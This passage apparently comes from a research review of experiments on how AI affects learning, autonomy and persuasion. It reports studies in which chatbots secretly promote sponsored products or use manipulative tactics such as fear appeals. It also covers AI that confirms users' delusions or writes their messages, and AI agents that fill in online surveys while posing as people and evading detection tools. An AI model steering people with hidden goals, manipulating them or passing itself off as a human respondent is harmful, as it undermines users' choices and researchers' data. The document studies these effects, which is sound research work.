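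Edits and arguments are more informative if people first write something on their own. In the classroom experiment in *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026), students wrote an essay alone and then revised it with one of two chatbots. Both chatbots used the same language model and editor, and had instructions not to supply answers or essay text. Graders who don't know which chatbot a student used can then compare the first and last drafts. An argument that appears only in the last draft may still depend heavily on the chatbot's questions, so another essay written without AI would be a better test of what the student learned.

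### Testing people after the AI is gone

To distinguish what people learn from the help AI gives them while they use it, researchers can test everyone without AI, randomly assign people to practise with or without it, and then remove it. They then test people on old questions, to see whether they remember particular answers, and on new ones, to see whether they can solve similar questions. They repeat the test days or weeks later because effects can fade. For example, the persuasive effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured faded within a month.

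*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, then pupils practised and took an exam on similar problems without help. During practice, the control classes had only books and notes. Other classes also had either GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which was instructed to give hints instead of answers. In the next table, the score for each chatbot group is the control group's average plus the chatbot's estimated effect.

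| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by about half and lowered exam scores by about a sixth. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but left exam scores almost unchanged, with an interval from about −3 to +2 points. A researcher who looked only at practice scores would have concluded that both chatbots helped pupils learn. Pupils with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

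Hints may not fully explain the difference between the chatbots. GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, whereas GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time when asked for it. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, concludes that pupils did worse mainly because they used GPT Base as a "crutch", rather than because its errors misled them. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the estimated loss for problems on which GPT Base made no errors was 3.5 points, with an interval from about −9 to +2.

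In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) largely ruled out AI errors by giving GPT-5 the solution to every problem. In their first experiment, people worked on twelve fraction problems with or without the AI, then on three more after the researchers removed it without warning. People who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

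Part of that gap probably came from the exclusion rule. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass with the AI's help. This removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues based exclusions on a test taken before the AI appeared, and the gap in correct answers shrank to 6 points (71% against 77%). That gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the gap was 13 points.

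In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. This fits the idea that hints do less harm, but people chose how to use the AI. Those who said they hadn't used it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group, although both groups had practised without help. The people who didn't use the AI were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with, and the same may be true of those who asked for hints.

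These experiments tested people immediately after practice, so they don't show whether the losses last. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* describes a later classroom experiment that gave every pupil an AI tutor and varied how its problems were ordered. Using an algorithm to choose each pupil's next problem raised exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations compared with a fixed order from easy to hard.

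### Fact-checking ten days later

Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, tested whether an AI fact-checker teaches people to check claims themselves. The study had 961 American participants and four conditions:

- Summary: Althea, the AI fact-checker, gave a verdict with supporting sources.
- Exploratory: Althea guided people through the evidence and asked for their view at each stage.
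- Self-search: people checked claims with whatever websites or tools they would normally use.
- Random News: people read unrelated news and checked nothing.

The researchers predicted that the two versions of Althea would produce the largest immediate gains. They also reasoned that if AI help taught a lasting skill, people who had used Althea would still outperform both other groups about ten days later, when they no longer had it. The later test included five claims that were new to everyone. All groups except Self-search also rejudged five claims from the first session.

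| Condition | Correct at first test | Old claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summary | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Exploratory | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Self-search | 73.2% | Not tested | 77.1% |
| Random News | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |

The immediate gains were as predicted. Ten days later, people who had used Althea were still 8 to 9 points ahead of the Random News group on the old claims, so they seem to have remembered some of the corrections. They had no advantage on new claims. A rough calculation from the published tests gives an interval for this difference of about −8 to +7 points for Summary and −11 to +5 for Exploratory. The study could have missed a small gain in skill, but not one close to the immediate improvement of about 25 points.

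People in the Exploratory group used an average of 4.0 of the five types of checking strategy, compared with 3.1 in the Summary group, but using more types did not predict accuracy ten days later. The Exploratory version also showed people professional fact-checkers' ratings, such as "True", so they often didn't have to work out the answer themselves. A version that withheld those ratings might teach more.

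The strong result for Self-search, which Churina and colleagues emphasise, is much less secure. They recruited that group later instead of randomly assigning people to it alongside the others, and only 45.8% returned for the second test, compared with 67% to 75% of the other groups. When the researchers removed enough of the group's best scores to allow for the difference in return rates, its average fell to between 63% and 67%, which was still higher than the other groups' averages but no longer significantly so.

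A simpler possible explanation is that some of the people who returned searched the web again, although they were meant to judge the new claims without tools. Those who returned scored 77.1% on these claims, close to the 75.8% they had scored in the first session, when they could search. Recording browser activity in both sessions and randomising all four conditions together would show whether people learn to judge claims by searching for themselves.

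### Features that make people think first

Designers can try to protect people's reasoning by making users think before they accept an answer. The hypothetical assistant could ask for the user's own answer first, or reply with a question.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested such questions with 214 people doing writing tasks. An AI produced a draft and a plan of the steps it would follow. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, and another answered what-if questions about changing a key step. A third group answered both kinds, and a control group answered neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without a detectable increase in mental effort. But both in the experiment and in separate interviews with 12 people, users thought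 the what-if questions were more helpful.

Such features can take a lot of time. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), practice with a Socratic tutor averaged 13.3 minutes, compared with 6.8 to 7.3 minutes for tutors that gave the correct answer or an explanation. People still rated the Socratic tutor 0.38 standard deviations less burdensome than the tutors that only explained, although the researchers had expected the opposite. In *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing* (2026), people took about twice as long to revise a problem with Socratic help as with direct suggestions. They also reported a somewhat higher workload and less enjoyment, but neither difference was significant.

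If a Socratic tutor improves test scores, the extra time might be the reason. A fair test would include a control group that spends the same 13 minutes on more problems.

Questions also help little if someone can't answer them. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) tested several styles of AI reply on people evaluating information. Among people who changed their initial answer, 55.8% reached the correct one after a direct reply, but only 6.7% did after Socratic questions. The researchers suggest that people who couldn't answer the questions had no reason to change their minds. The experiment measured immediate help, so it doesn't show which style teaches people more.

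### When relying on the AI is reasonable

People don't need to be able to do everything that a dependable tool does for them. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) treats handing a specific task to a tool such as a spell-checker as rational, and distinguishes this from accepting AI output uncritically. Shaw and Nave also acknowledge that deferring to a better system may be the best policy.

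Their own results support this. If the AI is right with probability x, people who respond to it as their participants did would solve (31.5 + 39.5x)% of the puzzles. That is more than the 45.8% people solved alone whenever x is above about 0.36. An AI that was wrong half the time would still raise the average to about 51%. One that was right 90% of the time would raise it to about 67%, and someone who always copied that AI would solve 90%. On these puzzles, people with a good AI would lose more by ignoring it than by trusting it too much.

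Whether such reliance is harmful depends on how it affects people's own ability. A low score after the AI is removed could mean that people got worse, or that they missed practice that helped others improve. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by comparing the score with both the same people's earlier score and a control group's, as in this invented example.

| What happened | AI group before | AI group with AI | AI group later, without AI | Control group before | Control group later |
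| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delegation with no loss of skill | 60% | 85% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Missed learning | 60% | 85% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Lost ability | 60% | 85% | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The tests before and after AI use have to be equally difficult, or a harder final test will look like lost ability. The experiment by Bastani and colleagues had no matching test before practice, so the lower exam scores with GPT Base may reflect missed learning rather than lost ability. Missed learning still matters for a pupil who is supposed to be learning mathematics, but slower long division may not matter for an accountant who will always have a calculator.

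Researchers should also measure how well people catch the AI's mistakes, since this may require the skill they have stopped practising. In a final test, they could give everyone an AI that is occasionally wrong and compare how many errors each group corrects. They could then give everyone a short refresher and test them without AI again. If the AI group quickly caught up, its members had probably become rusty, and the time they saved might be worth more than the skill they had temporarily lost.

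## Measuring autonomy

Autonomy has no agreed measure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers have not even settled on a definition of it for people's interactions with AI. Studies use the word in at least five senses:

- Feeling in control. Psychologists call this the sense of agency, and Daniel Wegner argued that it is a poor guide to what actually causes people's actions.
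- Having real options. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an autonomous person needs an adequate range of options as well as the ability to choose.
- Forming a view through one's own reasoning. Immanuel Kant, in a 1784 essay, urged people to use their own understanding without another person's guidance.
- Acting on values one endorses. For the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, an addict who wishes not to want the drug does not take it freely.
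- Being free of hidden influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's weaknesses.

An AI can affect one of these without affecting the others. For example, a chatbot may steer a shopper's choice of book even when the shopper has thousands of real options.

### Asking people whether they felt in control

The easiest measure is a questionnaire. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) proposes asking older adults whether they can direct a conversation with an AI agent and change its settings. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, used six questions about control. The latter paper also describes indirect measures, such as people's estimates of the time between an action and its effect, but cites doubts about whether these predict anything that matters to users.

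People can report only the influence they notice. Suppose an assistant helps people choose between two phone plans, A and B, and its maker earns a commission on Plan B. A researcher randomly assigns 200 people to a neutral version and 200 to a version with hidden instructions to promote Plan B. After everyone chooses, the researcher tells both groups about the commission, tells the second group how the assistant steered them, and lets both groups choose again.

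| Measure | Neutral version | Hidden goal | Difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0.0 (−0.2 to 0.2) |
| Chose Plan B | 30% | 50% | 20 points (11 to 29) |
| Chose Plan B after disclosure | 30% | 42% | 12 points (3 to 21) |

The hidden goal raised the share of people choosing Plan B by 20 percentage points, and 8 of those points disappeared once people knew about the steering. The other 12 may reflect choices that people endorse, or the assistant's arguments may have left an impression that disclosure doesn't remove. A researcher with only the questionnaire would conclude that the hidden goal had no effect on people's autonomy.

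Real users also misjudge what influences them. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them as such. Noticing the influence may not prevent it. Participants in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) recognised what a personalised AI was doing, but their rankings still changed, and the study detected no corresponding shift in their ratings of the AI.

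### Refusing, paying and comparing options

Researchers can instead record whether people override the AI, decline its help or switch it off. Like the reliance level, these records don't show whether someone who never overrides an assistant has good reason to trust it or doesn't know that it is steering them. A more informative test would have the AI occasionally recommend something the person had earlier said they did not want. Even then, people may keep an AI switched on only because the work would take hours without it.

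Another measure of autonomy is how much people will pay to decide for themselves. Suppose Ana would earn $5.00 on average by choosing investments alone and $5.60 by letting an AI choose, yet would pay up to 40 cents to keep the decision. She appears to value control at $1.00, the 40 cents she would pay plus the 60 cents in earnings she would give up. But if she wrongly expects to earn $6.00 alone, overconfidence explains the whole 40 cents. The researcher should therefore ask what she expects to earn. Her willingness to pay also doesn't show whether the AI influenced her decision, because she might pay to make a choice it had already talked her into.

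Researchers can test whether an AI narrows people's thinking by asking them to list the options they considered, but the length of the list can mislead. An assistant that describes ten phone plans and praises one makes the list longer while steering the choice, whereas a good adviser may make it shorter by ruling out plans with no signal where the person lives.

Similarity across users is the chance that two randomly chosen people picked the same option, or Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share who chose option i. In the phone-plan example it is 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% with the neutral version and 50% with the hidden goal, so choices became more varied even though the assistant was pushing everyone towards the same plan. Similarity can also rise for a good reason, such as an AI helping everyone find the cheapest plan.

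### Whether people stand by a choice after disclosure

The closest of these measures to a test for hidden influence is asking people to reconsider once they know how the AI tried to influence them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used this measure with 2,012 frequent readers of e-books, who each chose a book to receive. The researchers secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with a search engine that ranked those books higher, and 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to promote them. Fewer than one in four users of that chatbot reported noticing any bias, and chatbot users were more satisfied than search users.

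Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking $1, and chose again after learning which books were sponsored. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot and by 1.2 points in the search group. Salvi and colleagues conclude that people largely stood by their choices.

The fall is larger than it looks, because only about 35% had kept the book in the first place, and about one in seven of them changed their minds. People with sponsored books made up about 61% of the main chatbot group. If they were the only ones who changed their minds, the figure for them would be nearly one in four.

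The alternative to the book was also a dollar, not a different book, so someone who resented the steering but preferred the book to a dollar would count as endorsing the choice. Letting people choose again from the whole catalogue would be a better test, although they may stick with their first choice out of pride.

### Believing that an AI can predict one's choice

An AI can change people's choices without recommending anything. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 1,305 people, based on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. Participants could take two boxes, A and B, or only Box B. Box A contained $1, and Box B contained either $3 or nothing. Participants were told that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B contained $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take only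 that box.

Since the contents were fixed, taking both boxes always paid $1 more. But some people treat their choice as evidence of what the AI predicted, so they expect Box B to contain $3 if they take only that box and nothing if they take both. In the first two experiments, the control group had the same payoffs, but a random device filled Box B. The third experiment used hypothetical situations, such as deciding whether to decline a job interview because another employer may have predicted one's loyalty. Its control group had no prediction.

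| Experiment | Gave up the sure gain, control | Gave up the sure gain, AI prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 26.0% | 41.0% |
| 2, no interaction beforehand | 15.3% | 45.0% |
| 2, after interacting with the system | 15.3% | 42.0% |
| 3, hypothetical situations | 10.6% | 26.7% |

The AI made no real predictions, so the effect came entirely from what people believed about it. Predictions by a human expert had a larger effect in the third experiment (36.6%), so the effect is not specific to AI.

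Naito and Shirado suggest that the AI made people more likely to treat their choice as evidence of what it had predicted. The results only partly support this. Someone who reasons this way expects 3q dollars from Box B alone and 1 + 3(1 − q) dollars from both boxes, where q is the chance that the AI predicts correctly. Box B alone is therefore better only when q is above two thirds. Participants in the second experiment put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, which makes taking both boxes the better choice ($2.14 against $1.86). Estimates were also similar between people who took one box and those who took both. Some participants may have misunderstood the task, as perhaps did the 15.3% who gave up a dollar with a random device.

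In the fourth experiment, people chose five times between taking both boxes and taking only Box B, and saw the result each time. When the AI always predicted that they would take both, anyone who took only Box B got nothing, but 30.6% still did so in the last round. Many others switched to taking both, which made the AI's unchanging prediction more accurate, and an observer could have mistaken this for the AI learning to predict people.

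These experiments show why it helps to separate the meanings of autonomy. Participants kept both options and had no advice to override, but their reasoning apparently changed. However, the claim that AI narrowed the futures they considered is an inference from their choices, because Naito and Shirado did not ask them to list the outcomes they thought possible.

### Advice with a hidden goal

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. It defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion, by contrast, is open about its goals and relies on facts and sound reasons.

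Participants gave their view on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or compared two invented health supplements. One group then talked to an AI with a hidden goal of promoting one side and instructions not to deceive. Another talked to an AI that also had instructions to use manipulative tactics. A control group read cards that favoured one side. The next table, calculated from the published results, shows how many people who began on the opposite side switched sides.

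| Topic | Cards | AI with hidden goal | AI also told to manipulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the finance task, the AI also made people more willing to stake a real bonus on their chosen strategy than the cards did (60–62% versus 52%).

Counting manipulative tactics would not have predicted these results. On public policy, the instruction to manipulate raised the share of replies containing tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not significantly increase the number of people who changed sides. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports a trial with 233 people in which an AI with a hidden objective moved participants towards harmful options. Giving the AI explicit manipulation strategies did not increase the harm. The count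 is also uncertain because the language model that identified the tactics did well on clear cases but agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set chosen to be difficult.

Akbulut and colleagues compared a conversation with an AI to a set of cards, so they did not isolate the effect of hiding the AI's goal. An AI that openly argued for the same fund might have persuaded just as many people. Finance participants rated the AI about 3.8 out of 5 for treating their best decision as its main priority, although it had a hidden goal. This resembles the phone-plan example, but nobody rated an AI without a hidden goal, so the experiment cannot show whether such an AI would have been rated differently.

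### Following personal advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute studied advice with no such goal. They randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to spend 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship issue with GPT-4o, or to chat with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. By then, well-being was about the same in both groups.

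People followed advice about serious matters nearly as readily as other advice. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% reported following the advice they got. Luettgau and colleagues worry that users don't consider the stakes when deciding whether to follow advice. But the researchers did not randomise the stakes. An AI rated them from the transcripts, and the high-stakes advice may often have been good.

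A high rate of following advice does not show a loss of autonomy. Someone who had already decided to exercise more could truthfully report following advice to do so. Recording people's plans before the conversation could have identified such cases. The study randomised whether the AI had personal information about the user, and having it raised the rate of following advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The increase could mean that the advice suited people's goals better, or that it was just more persuasive. To tell these apart, the follow-up survey would have to include questions on whether people's actions fitted their values and whether they would make the same choice again.

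### Signs of disempowerment in real conversations

Long-term effects on people's values are hard to produce in an experiment, so *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of them in real use. Its Anthropic-led team used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The team considers people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. By this definition, deferring to an AI or losing a skill is not disempowering in itself.

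Because transcripts seldom show what a user values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as an AI confirming a delusion or writing a user's messages to a partner. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and under 1% of those about software.

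These rates are approximate. The classifier's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose test of agreement on a four-level scale. If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, such errors would make up about two thirds of the 0.076% rated severe.

The researchers also looked for regret. Some users sent messages that the AI had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me". But most of those who seemed to have adopted false beliefs expressed no regret, and a user who regrets something may never tell the chatbot. Counting expressions of regret therefore misses the people whose beliefs are most distorted. Approval ratings are no better, since users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favourably than average. People also prefer to return to a sycophantic chatbot, so willingness to use a chatbot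 again is a poor measure too.

The analysis is observational and has no comparison group, so it cannot show that Claude caused anyone's beliefs or actions. For example, someone in a crisis may be more likely both to ask an AI what to do and to regret the result. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of disempowerment became more common during 2025 in conversations that users had rated, but could not tell whether this was because the AI, its users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed.

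### Whether accurate, open advice can reduce autonomy

If an AI states its purpose and changes someone's mind with accurate, balanced facts, it has used rational persuasion and respected the person's autonomy, by the definition that Akbulut and colleagues use. On this view, the relevant measures are whether the AI's claims are true, whether it selects facts fairly, whether people know its purpose, and whether they stand by their decision afterwards. Fair selection matters because an AI can mislead people with true facts, as the conspiracy experiments showed. A change of opinion, a high rate of following advice or greater similarity between users is not evidence of harm under this definition.

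Others would say that even good advice can reduce people's autonomy if it replaces their own judgment. Sharma and colleagues argue that an AI risks disempowering users when it substitutes its values for theirs, even with good intentions. Researchers with this view would also want to measure whether people considered other options, whether they can explain their decision, and how well they reason without the AI. They would look at how similar different users' answers are too, at least on questions of value that have no single right answer.

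An experiment on transparency gives each side some support. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with a chatbot told to persuade them with facts and evidence. Only the disclosure varied between participants.

| Disclosure before the conversation | Average shift towards the chatbot's side (0–100 scale) |
| --- | --- |
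| None | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| Label, persuasive goal and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made almost no difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Revealing the goal and instructions halved the effect. If hidden purpose reduces autonomy, the half that disappeared is the worrying part, and the remaining 6.3 points are closer to rational persuasion. But people who learn of a motive may also dismiss sound arguments, in which case disclosure made their reasoning worse. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr do not report how accurate the chatbot's claims were, so we can't tell from the experiment whether this happened. The disclosure also revealed that the chatbot had instructions to hide its goal, so a chatbot that was open from the start might have lost less of its influence.

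Disclosure did less in the book experiment. A warning and "Sponsored" labels lowered the share of people choosing sponsored books from 61.2% to 55.5%, but the change was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives an interval for the change of −13 to +1 points, so disclosure may have helped somewhat but did not come close to halving the chatbot's 39-point advantage over search. People may guard their political opinions more carefully than their choice of a free book, and they may also react more strongly to reading a chatbot's instructions than to seeing a label.

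Some people judge autonomy mainly by whether the AI is open and accurate, while others care about whether people reason independently. Both sides could accept an experiment that used only fact-checked, balanced claims and told everyone the AI's purpose. Researchers would randomly assign people either to work through a question themselves before hearing the AI's case or to hear it straight away. Weeks later, everyone would say whether they stood by their view, give their reasons and respond to an objection they had not heard before. If both groups were equally likely to stand by their views, people who care mainly about openness and accuracy would see no loss of autonomy in hearing the AI first. People who care about independent reasoning would still see a loss if the group that heard the AI first was worse at answering the objection.

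## What can go wrong when the experiment is run

A well-designed experiment can still produce wrong results if participants drop out, cheat or are bots. Paskov and colleagues grouped the problems that 16 practitioners described into nine challenges, then rated how much each one stems from the nature of language models.

| Rating | Challenges |
| --- | --- |
| Specific to language models | The AI changes during the study |
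| Known from other trials, but the usual remedies fall short | Choosing a control condition; differences in people's skill with AI; contamination and spillovers between groups; participants' expectations of AI |
| Known from other trials, and the usual remedies mostly work | Measuring the right outcome; recruiting the right people; documenting the study; applying results to other models and later dates |

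The ratings are the researchers' judgments, not the interviewees'. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the list may miss problems that arise inside companies. Nearly all the studies the interviewees discussed compared people who had AI with people who did not. A trial that compares two versions of one assistant avoids some of the listed problems because everyone in it has AI.

### Participants who drop out or refuse to work without AI

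Dropout biases a comparison when different kinds of people leave each group. Suppose 100 people use an assistant that asks them questions, 100 use a plain version, and the questions have no effect on accuracy. In each group, half the users are careful and get 80% of answers right, and half are casual and get 40% right. Nobody leaves the plain version, so its average is 60%. If 20 casual users tire of the questions and leave, the remaining 80 average 65%, and the questions appear to help. If 20 careful users left instead, the average would be 55%, and the questions would appear to reduce accuracy.

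The researcher can calculate how much the dropout might matter. Removing the 20 best scorers from the plain group lowers its average to 55%, and removing the 20 worst raises it to 65%. The other group averaged 65%, so the effect on people who would stay with either version is between 0 and 10 points. This assumes that the questions didn't retain anyone who would have left the plain version. Kelly and colleagues recommend tracking dropout by group while the study runs, with thresholds for pausing it set in advance. Batista and Griffiths's experiment, where far more people left one group than another, might have triggered such a pause.

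People can also decline to join an experiment because they don't want to risk having to work without AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it repeated an experiment on software developers. Experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each one. In the first experiment, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The second began that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for developers from the first experiment (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new recruits (15% less to 9% more).

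METR considers these new estimates unreliable. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had banned AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to decline.

When developers hold back tasks from an experiment, the results tend to understate the benefit of AI. If AI halves the time for four of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other six, the developer saves 20% of the total time. If the developer submits only the other six, the experiment will find no saving. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to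 shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. This fits METR's view that its estimates are too low, although AI's effect on tasks nobody submitted cannot be measured from these data.

METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which it chooses the tasks. It could also assign each developer to work either with AI or without it for the whole experiment. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part. Refusals may also affect studies that test people's reasoning after removing an AI, because the people who depend on AI most may be the least willing to volunteer.

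### Control participants who use their own AI

Contamination usually makes an AI's effect look smaller. Suppose an AI raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, but 30% of the control group secretly uses an equivalent AI. The control group then averages 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 70 = 63%, so the measured difference falls from 10 points to 7. More generally, it is

E × (u − c)

where E is the effect of using the AI, u is the share of the treatment group that uses it, and c is the share of the control group that uses an equivalent. If only 80% of the treatment group used the AI, the difference would fall to 5 points. Detecting a difference of 7 points instead of 10 takes about twice as many people.

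Excluding participants who cheated can make the estimate worse. Suppose they are weaker at the task and would have averaged 50% without AI. The honest 70% of the control group then average about 64%, and comparing them with the whole treatment group gives a difference of less than 6 points. Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. These admissions are more useful for estimating c than for deciding whom to exclude.

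Kelly and colleagues recommend comparing everyone by assigned group (an intention-to-treat analysis) and reporting an estimate adjusted for actual use as a check. In the example, the adjusted estimate is 7 / 0.7 = 10 points. This is right only if the secret users gain as much from AI as everyone else and the 30% figure is accurate. That figure may be too low, because some people won't confess even under an amnesty.

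Researchers can prevent some cheating by lending participants restricted laptops or blocking AI websites. Paying for correct answers makes people try harder, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

### Participants who guess the purpose, and models that change

People who know what an experiment is testing may try to produce the expected result. Someone who expects AI to help may also work harder when they have it, which would make the AI look more useful than it is. But people may resist an AI that they know is trying to persuade them, which would make it look less persuasive than it is. Researchers usually cannot hide that someone is using a chatbot, but they can hide which feature they are testing. An advertisement for the label experiment should mention an AI assistant but not its "not sure" labels, and any questions about the labels should come last.

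Asking participants what they suspect can give away the purpose of the experiment. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The researchers never asked them to guess, because most had several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. Asking at the end is safer, but researchers should not exclude everyone who guessed the purpose. If only one group saw labels, for example, people in that group are more likely to guess it, so the exclusions would make the groups differ.

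Updates to the model can bias results in either direction. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests, although its name hadn't changed, and could no longer get the earlier version. If researchers assign people at random throughout the study and everyone's AI changes on the same day, the comparison is still fair, but the result is an average over two different AIs. If they instead test the plain assistant in March and the labelled one in April, and an update between the two tests makes answers more accurate, the improvement could look like a benefit of the labels.

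The researcher can use a fixed, dated version of the model and also send the AI the same hundred questions every day to check for sudden changes in its answers.

### Answers that no participant wrote

Many of these experiments recruit participants from online panels, where some of the responses now come from AI. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) describes a program that completes surveys with coherent, plausible answers. He argues that researchers can no longer treat a coherent answer as evidence that a person wrote it.

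Estimates of how often such programs take part differ widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms and reports detecting automated respondents in 11–16% of cases on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and at most 1% elsewhere. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that 6–41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

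Both sets of figures are open to doubt. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the survey company Prolific funded the study with the lower figures, and Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check its detection tool. The tool caught all 125 surveys completed by five known AI agents, but that does not show it would catch an agent built to evade it. The higher figures may include people who were not paying attention or who copied answers from a chatbot. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others confuse separate risks and overstate the problem. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

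Researchers agree more widely that some human participants get help from chatbots. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) used copying, pasting and participants' own reports to flag suspected cases in a survey about drones, which came to 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* gives a similar figure for Prolific, about 9% of 928 people. Its simulations suggest that cheating at this rate can shrink observed effects by 10% and raise the required sample size by up to 30%.

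Cheating can do more damage in experiments on AI. The suspected cheaters in that study outperformed other participants by up to 1.5 standard deviations. If 9% of a control group cheated on a test of unassisted reasoning and each gained 1.5 standard deviations, the group's average would rise by 0.09 × 1.5, or about 0.14 standard deviations. If the AI's true benefit were 0.25 standard deviations, this could hide more than half of it.

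Asking participants not to use AI is easy and may reduce its use. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin flagged suspected AI use in none of the 50 people they asked not to use it, compared with 4 of the 50 in the ordinary survey. These numbers are too small to prove that asking works. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk seemed to reduce AI use, but 29.4% of the responses were then of low quality, such as "yes" in answer to an open-ended question. Screening out fast responses would not help much, because suspected AI users were no faster than others. Researchers should do as much screening as possible before random assignment, so that it cannot remove different kinds of people from each group.

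### The wrong people or too short a task

Samples often differ from the people who will use the AI. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees studied law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Suppose the "not sure" label lowers acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points among daily chatbot users and by 14 points among everyone else. If daily users make up 80% of the sample but only 40% of the assistant's real users, the study would find an average fall of 6 points when the real figure is 10. It would overestimate the fall if the label worked better for daily users. Researchers can correct for this by reweighting the sample, but only if they have measured how often people use chatbots.

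Brief tasks can exaggerate effects because participants concentrate on one question with few distractions. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations averaging nine minutes shifted political opinions by 8 points or more. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment with a very different result. The persuasion in that experiment was covert, so the setting may not be the only reason for the difference. An experiment could separate the two explanations by testing both open and covert persuasion in a single session and over several weeks.

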